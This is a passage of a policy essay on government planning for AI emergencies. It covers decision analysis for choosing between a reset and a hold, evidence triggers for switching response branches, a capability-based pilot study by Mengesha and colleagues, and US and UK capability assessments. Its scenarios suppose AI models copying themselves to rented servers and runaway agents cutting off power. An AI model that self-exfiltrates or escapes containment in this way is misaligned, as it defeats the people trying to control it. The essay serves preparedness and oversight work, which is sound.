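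If the investigation takes six hours, responders without containment would lose 30 by waiting, twice what they would save by knowing the cause. They would therefore reset without knowing it and expect to lose 37. With containment, they would lose 6 while they waited and 22 afterwards, or 28 in all. In this case containment is worth having if the loss from putting it in place is less than 9.

Learning whether there is an adversary is most useful when a reset and a hold have the same expected loss. If *q* is the chance of an adversary, the expected loss is 10 + 90*q* for a reset and 40 + 10*q* for a hold, so the two are equal when *q* is 37.5%.

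| Chance of an adversary | Best choice without knowing | Value of knowing the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Reset | 2.5 |
| 30% | Reset | 15 |
| 37.5% | Either | 18.75 |
| 60% | Hold | 12 |
| 90% | Hold | 3 |

Real evidence is rarely conclusive. If investigators had a test that gave the right answer 80% of the time, whichever the cause, acting on its result would reduce the expected loss by 7.8, to 29.2. That is about half the reduction they would get from knowing the cause for certain. It would justify waiting about an hour and a half for the result if each hour of delay added 5 to the loss, or nearly eight hours if each added 1.

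These limits assume that investigators know how long they will need, and often they don't. If they find nothing in three hours, responders have lost 15 whatever they do next. The same calculation will then seem to justify another three hours, and three more after that. A plan can guard against this by setting a deadline in advance. When it arrives, responders must take whichever branch looks better on the evidence they have.

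### Who can switch branches, and on what evidence?

The break-even point works as a standard of proof. In the example, responders should switch to a hold once the chance of an adversary passes 37.5%, before an adversary becomes the more likely explanation. A criminal court needs much stronger evidence, and so does a government before it publicly accuses another country. The same evidence may be strong enough to suspend an employee's access but too weak for an arrest. So a plan should set a separate standard for each decision instead of making everyone wait for an official finding about the cause.

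Wasil and colleagues suggested that governments choose "red-lines" or "triggers" in advance for activating their emergency plans. Branches need triggers as well. For leaked weights, a company and its government might agree on rules like these:

| Branch | Evidence that opens it | Who can open it | Who can close it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | A public link to the file, and no sign of a break-in | The security team | Anyone who finds signs of a break-in |
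| Insider | A staff account copied the file outside its normal work | The head of security | The head of security and a lawyer, together |
| Model copying itself | The copying began in a process that the model controlled | Anyone on call | Specialists who have read the model's transcripts |
| Foreign state | An intelligence agency links the tools or servers to a state | The company for technical steps, ministers for diplomacy | The same people, each for their own steps |

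These rules make it easier to enter a cautious branch than to leave it. The invented losses support this, because the loss from a mistaken reset is 50 greater than from a hold, while the loss from a needless hold is 30 greater than from a reset. Whoever closes a cautious branch should also have no stake in the work it is holding up, because an engineer with a stalled project has a motive to believe the cause was an accident.

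If a branch is too easy to open, there will be false alarms. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. One way to limit the damage from false alarms is to let a junior person order only reversible steps, and to have the order lapse after a few hours unless a senior person renews it.

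Governments also need to know who is in charge when the branch changes. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), Britain gives each serious risk to the department that handles the subject day to day. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister gave the example of a national power outage, which the energy department leads on from assessment to recovery.

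Britain also plans for when to change which department leads a response. The UK Government told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, has written an internal plan for each catastrophic risk. Each plan includes rough thresholds for the Cabinet Office to take over the response, and describes the roles and data this would require.

An AI emergency could need a similar rule based on evidence about the cause. Suppose the energy department is restoring power when engineers find that AI agents in a British data centre keep cutting it off. The energy department knows about substations, but somebody else may have to order the data centre to be isolated. The plan should name that person before a blackout happens.

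Different organisations will often hold the evidence and the power to act on it. An AI company has the logs, a cloud provider can switch off a server, and only a government can compel either of them. Mengesha therefore proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies, and each AI company, cloud provider, infrastructure operator and government agency would file an if-then plan for them. Each plan would give the threshold for acting, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps.

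Comparing different organisations' plans might show, for example, that a cloud provider plans to shut down a suspect server when the AI company asks, the AI company plans to ask once the government approves, and the government plans to approve after hearing from the cloud provider. Each plan is sensible by itself, but together they would leave the server running because each organisation would be waiting for another.

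Mengesha wants the filings to include both the trigger and the reasoning that leads from a warning sign to an action. The case rests partly on experiments in which players had to cooperate to stay below a dangerous climate threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes.

Companies have reasons to resist precise triggers, which limit their freedom and mostly benefit other people. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. This could encourage companies to set triggers that are unlikely ever to be met. The proposal partly addresses this by having an independent panel set the standards for judging plans, and by rewarding better plans with benefits such as lighter regulation or access to public computing power.

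### Planning without agreed odds

The invented example depended entirely on the 30% chance of an adversary, and nobody has enough experience of hostile AI agents to defend a figure like that. Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how one event leads to another. Mengesha argues that plans based on forecasts tend to fail in these situations, either because people can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or because they trust it too much and are unprepared when events turn out differently.

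An alternative is Robust Decision Making, in which analysts test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find those in which it fails. They look for actions that work acceptably in many futures, even if another action would work better in the most likely one. They also agree on signposts, which are observations that would make them revise the strategy. Dutch flood planners, American defence planners and financial supervisors have all used methods of this kind.

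Suppose one official in the example thinks the chance of an adversary is 10% and another thinks it is 60%:

| Response | Expected loss at 10% | Expected loss at 60% | Highest expected loss | Most they could lose by choosing wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick reset | 19 | 64 | 64 | 18 |
| Prolonged hold | 41 | 46 | 46 | 22 |

They should hold if they want to minimise the highest expected loss, and reset if they want to limit how much worse they do than the best available choice. They can decide without agreeing on the odds, but they still have to agree on which of these goals to pursue.

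### How capability-based planning works

In an August 2026 study, Mengesha and colleagues apply this way of thinking to AI emergencies. They begin with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI used in biology, and AI used in cyberattacks. Within each class, they try to make the scenarios as varied as possible, without considering which are likely.

To do this, they choose three questions for each class, which they call axes. Each axis has two possible answers, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and they aim to find a scenario for each. If several scenarios fit one combination, they prefer the most severe.

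| Axis | Question | Classes that use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concentration | Is access to the AI capability concentrated or widespread? | Loss of control, biology, cyber |
| Kind of harm | Is the harm tangible or intangible? | Loss of control |
| Self-improvement | Has AI begun repeatedly improving itself? | Loss of control |
| Intent | Does anybody deliberately aim at the outcome? | Power, biology, cyber |
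| Legitimacy | Does the actor have permission to use the AI this way? | Power, biology |
| Autonomy | Does the AI take the decisive step without a person's approval? | Power, cyber |

Four classes with eight combinations each would give 32 scenarios, but the total is 28 in the main text and 29 in one chart, so at least three combinations have no scenario. The loss-of-control class also leaves out intent, which Gruetzemacher uses to separate an accident from an adversary. The pilot therefore can't directly test whether accidental loss of control needs a different response from loss of control caused by an adversary.

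Next they define each government capability as a function and a target. For example, "contain" and "compute" together make the capability to cut off computing power. None of the 65 pairs on the full list includes who or what caused the emergency. The list is organised by what a government does, so officials can use it without settling whether to sort emergencies by cause or by effect.

They then rate each capability in each scenario. Three yes-or-no questions, called gates, come first:

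- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing could realistically replace it?

Each measure has two scores from 1 to 3. For effectiveness (E), 1 means the measure makes no visible difference and 3 means it changes the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) are the harm the measure itself does. For these, 1 means it takes only government money and effort, and 3 means it does harm for years afterwards or hurts people who were in little danger from the emergency.

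Raters judge each capability at the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know that it should act and agree to do so, and the measure can reach its target. The cause can affect the ratings by changing when that moment comes. If officials could not tell what was happening until the third day, raters would have to judge the measure as of that day, when it might do less good.

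Mengesha and colleagues can then rank the capabilities by different rules. For the "no-regret" rule, they count the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful:

no-regret count = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Here is how the count might work for cutting off computing power, with invented ratings:

| Scenario | A | E | X | Does it count? |
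| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model copies itself to a rented server | 1 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Agents spread through a cloud region that hospitals use | 1 | 3 | 3 | No, because the cut-off does severe harm |
| A gang runs a stolen model on its own machines | 1 | 1 | 1 | No, because the cut-off barely works |
| An AI company gains improper influence over ministers | 0 | – | – | No, because there is no need for a cut-off |

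The count here is one out of four. The name "no-regret" is somewhat too strong, because a capability can rank high under this rule and still do severe harm in a few scenarios. Even the scenarios included in the count can involve significant harm, since X can be 2. A government should treat a high count as a reason to acquire the capability, but it would still need to decide during the emergency whether to use it, as with the no-regret steps from RAND's exercise.

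### What the pilot found

The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities and gave each at most two ratings per scenario. They had neither the time nor the outside experts to do more. Rating all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios would mean 1,820 pairs, each requiring up to five judgements from each rater.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if a larger study confirmed this, a government could start work on those capabilities before deciding how much risk to take.

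That agreement is partly built in, because all five rules require a capability to be at least partly effective. The order changed under the one stricter rule, which counted only capabilities that could turn the crisis around. Under that rule, containing deployed AI systems passed in 32% of scenarios, more than any other capability, while mobilising institutions passed in just 4%. A government that bought only the capabilities at the top of the no-regret list might therefore be very well coordinated but unable to shut down an AI agent.

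Containment also stood out in the worst cases. Four of the 13 capabilities were useful only in existential scenarios: containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. This may partly reflect how harmful these measures are, because a measure that does severe harm fails the no-regret test in milder scenarios too.

Existing institutions could improvise some of the response to biological and cyber emergencies, but much less of the response to loss of control. The gap between what a response needed and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biology and 36% for cyber.

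If some loss-of-control emergencies do require 12 of the 13 capabilities, partial preparation may achieve very little. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 0.9¹² ≈ 28% of the time. At 99% each, the figure would be 89%. But the raters also counted capabilities as "necessary" if they matter only because other measures depend on them, which lengthens the list. Mengesha and colleagues also concede that such ratings are informed guesses, because no government has ever contained an AI system on this scale.

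### Does any label sort emergencies well?

The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much between scenarios in the same class as between classes. As an extreme, invented example, suppose four loss-of-control scenarios need 3, 6, 9 and 12 such capabilities, and four biological ones need 1, 4, 7 and 10. The averages are 7.5 and 5.5, but someone who knew only that the emergency was a loss of control could not tell whether to expect 3 or 12.

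Mengesha and colleagues conclude that planners learn more from the axes than from the class labels. Their classes mix effects and causes, since loss of control is a situation that responders face, while AI used in biology is a route to harm. If broad headings of either kind cover such varied cases, organising plans by one instead of the other may not help much.

A better remedy would be to open each chapter of a plan with a few questions about how the emergency differs from others under the same heading. Some of the axes would make good opening questions, because responders may learn within hours whether an agent is running in one data centre or in thousands of places, and whether a person still approves what it does. Establishing whether anybody intended the outcome could take weeks, so that question suits a later branch.

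The finding is tentative, however, because each class had only about seven scenarios. It is also probably exaggerated, because the team deliberately looked for scenarios that differed as much as possible within each class. Real emergencies in one class may resemble one another more.

To find out how much a shared plan could cover, one would have to compare which capabilities each scenario needs, not just how many. If one scenario needed three capabilities and another needed twelve that included those three, a common core would suit both very well. But two scenarios might each need six capabilities and have none in common.

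The study has other limits that matter for anyone who wants to use it:

- Another team would choose different classes and axes, and might find different gaps.
- Giving every scenario equal weight is not neutral, because the kinds of scenario that appear most often in the library then count for most.
- The ratings put capabilities in order but do not tell a government how to divide its budget.
- They describe what a competent government would need, and an actual government would have to check separately what it has.
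- They do not include triggers for action.

Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left out triggers. A government could use their method to decide what to buy, but it would still need a core with branches, or something similar, to decide when to use what it bought.

### The American list and the British assessment

Two governments have already tried capability-based planning on a national scale. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) was based on the same 15 scenarios as the draft that the Government Accountability Office reviewed in 2005. Over those two years, officials described the work in finer detail, expanding the catalogue from about 1,600 tasks to nearly 4,800, but they still grouped it under almost the same headings, with 37 capabilities instead of 36.

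The department said it included so many terrorist attacks among the scenarios to compensate for the country having less experience of terrorism than of natural disasters. This reasonably answers the complaint of bias, and the same reasoning would justify paying special attention to AI emergencies now. It also means the scenarios need regular revision, because officials gain experience and the dangers change. Mengesha and colleagues say that this set stayed fixed and kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

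The department suggested performance measures for each capability. For evacuation, these included telling people to take shelter within 15 minutes of the order, and moving everybody out within 72 hours if there was enough warning. The department called these measures guides rather than standards, which made it hard to say whether a city was ready.

After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required measurable targets for disaster preparedness. Jenkins (2011), in *Measuring Disaster Preparedness*, told the Senate that FEMA had still not completed them for the 37 capabilities. By then, Congress had provided more than $34 billion in preparedness grants since 2002. FEMA had also abandoned two programmes for measuring progress, one of them because states could not always supply accurate information. GAO later found that FEMA was still moving towards more quantitative data, and that it planned to assess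 the federal government's own capabilities but had not yet done so.

In 2011 FEMA replaced the list with a new set of "core capabilities". FEMA's *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities*, a discussion document, matched each old capability to a single new one. Several new capabilities, including "Cybersecurity" and "Forensics and Attribution", had no match on the old list. The old list did include counter-terrorism investigations, which FEMA matched to a different heading, but it did not include finding the source of an attack as a separate capability. An AI plan that starts from effects could easily repeat this omission, and its branches would then be of little use. The common core should therefore include investigators and the tools they need to read an agent's records.

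The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that officials still plan for common consequences "regardless of their cause". The National Capabilities Assessment tests how well this works. In 2026 officials examined 23 response capabilities against a set of reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team also "red-teamed" the assessment, looking for weaknesses as an opponent would. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office has said only that the government is dealing with its "systemic findings", so outsiders can't tell which capabilities did badly.

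| | US Target Capabilities List | UK National Capabilities Assessment | AI pilot by Mengesha and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios | 15, mostly terrorist attacks | Reasonable worst cases from national planning | 28, chosen to differ from one another |
| Capabilities | 37 | 23 | 65, of which the team rated 13 |
| Main question | What should the country be able to do? | How ready is the government? | What would an AI emergency require? |
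| Who checked it | Officials and outside groups, in workshops and reviews | A government red team | At most two raters for each judgement |
| Place of AI | No AI scenario, though one cyberattack | AI is a chronic risk in the public register | The whole subject |

A parallel assessment of local responders shows how hard it is to separate cause and effect in practice. The capabilities it has covered include one defined by a task (evacuation and shelter), one by an effect (excess deaths) and one by a cause (counter-terrorism). This mixture doesn't seem to have stopped local and national officials from finding gaps between their plans.

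AI is a more serious gap. Mengesha and colleagues regard the National Capabilities Assessment as the only way Britain currently has to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, because the register treats AI as a slow, long-term risk. Officials do have to consider how AI might worsen the sudden risks on the register, such as cyberattacks. But if they base the assessment on those risks, they could conclude that the country is ready for a blackout without asking who would isolate a data centre full of runaway agents. Mengesha and colleagues also found no body responsible for working out which capabilities would be needed across departments in an AI emergency.

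The government is reviewing how it assesses risks, partly to consider several scenarios for a risk instead of a single worst case. It expects to start applying the lessons in 2027. That would be a good time to add several versions of an AI emergency, each with a different cause, and to keep the cause from exercise participants until they have chosen their first steps.
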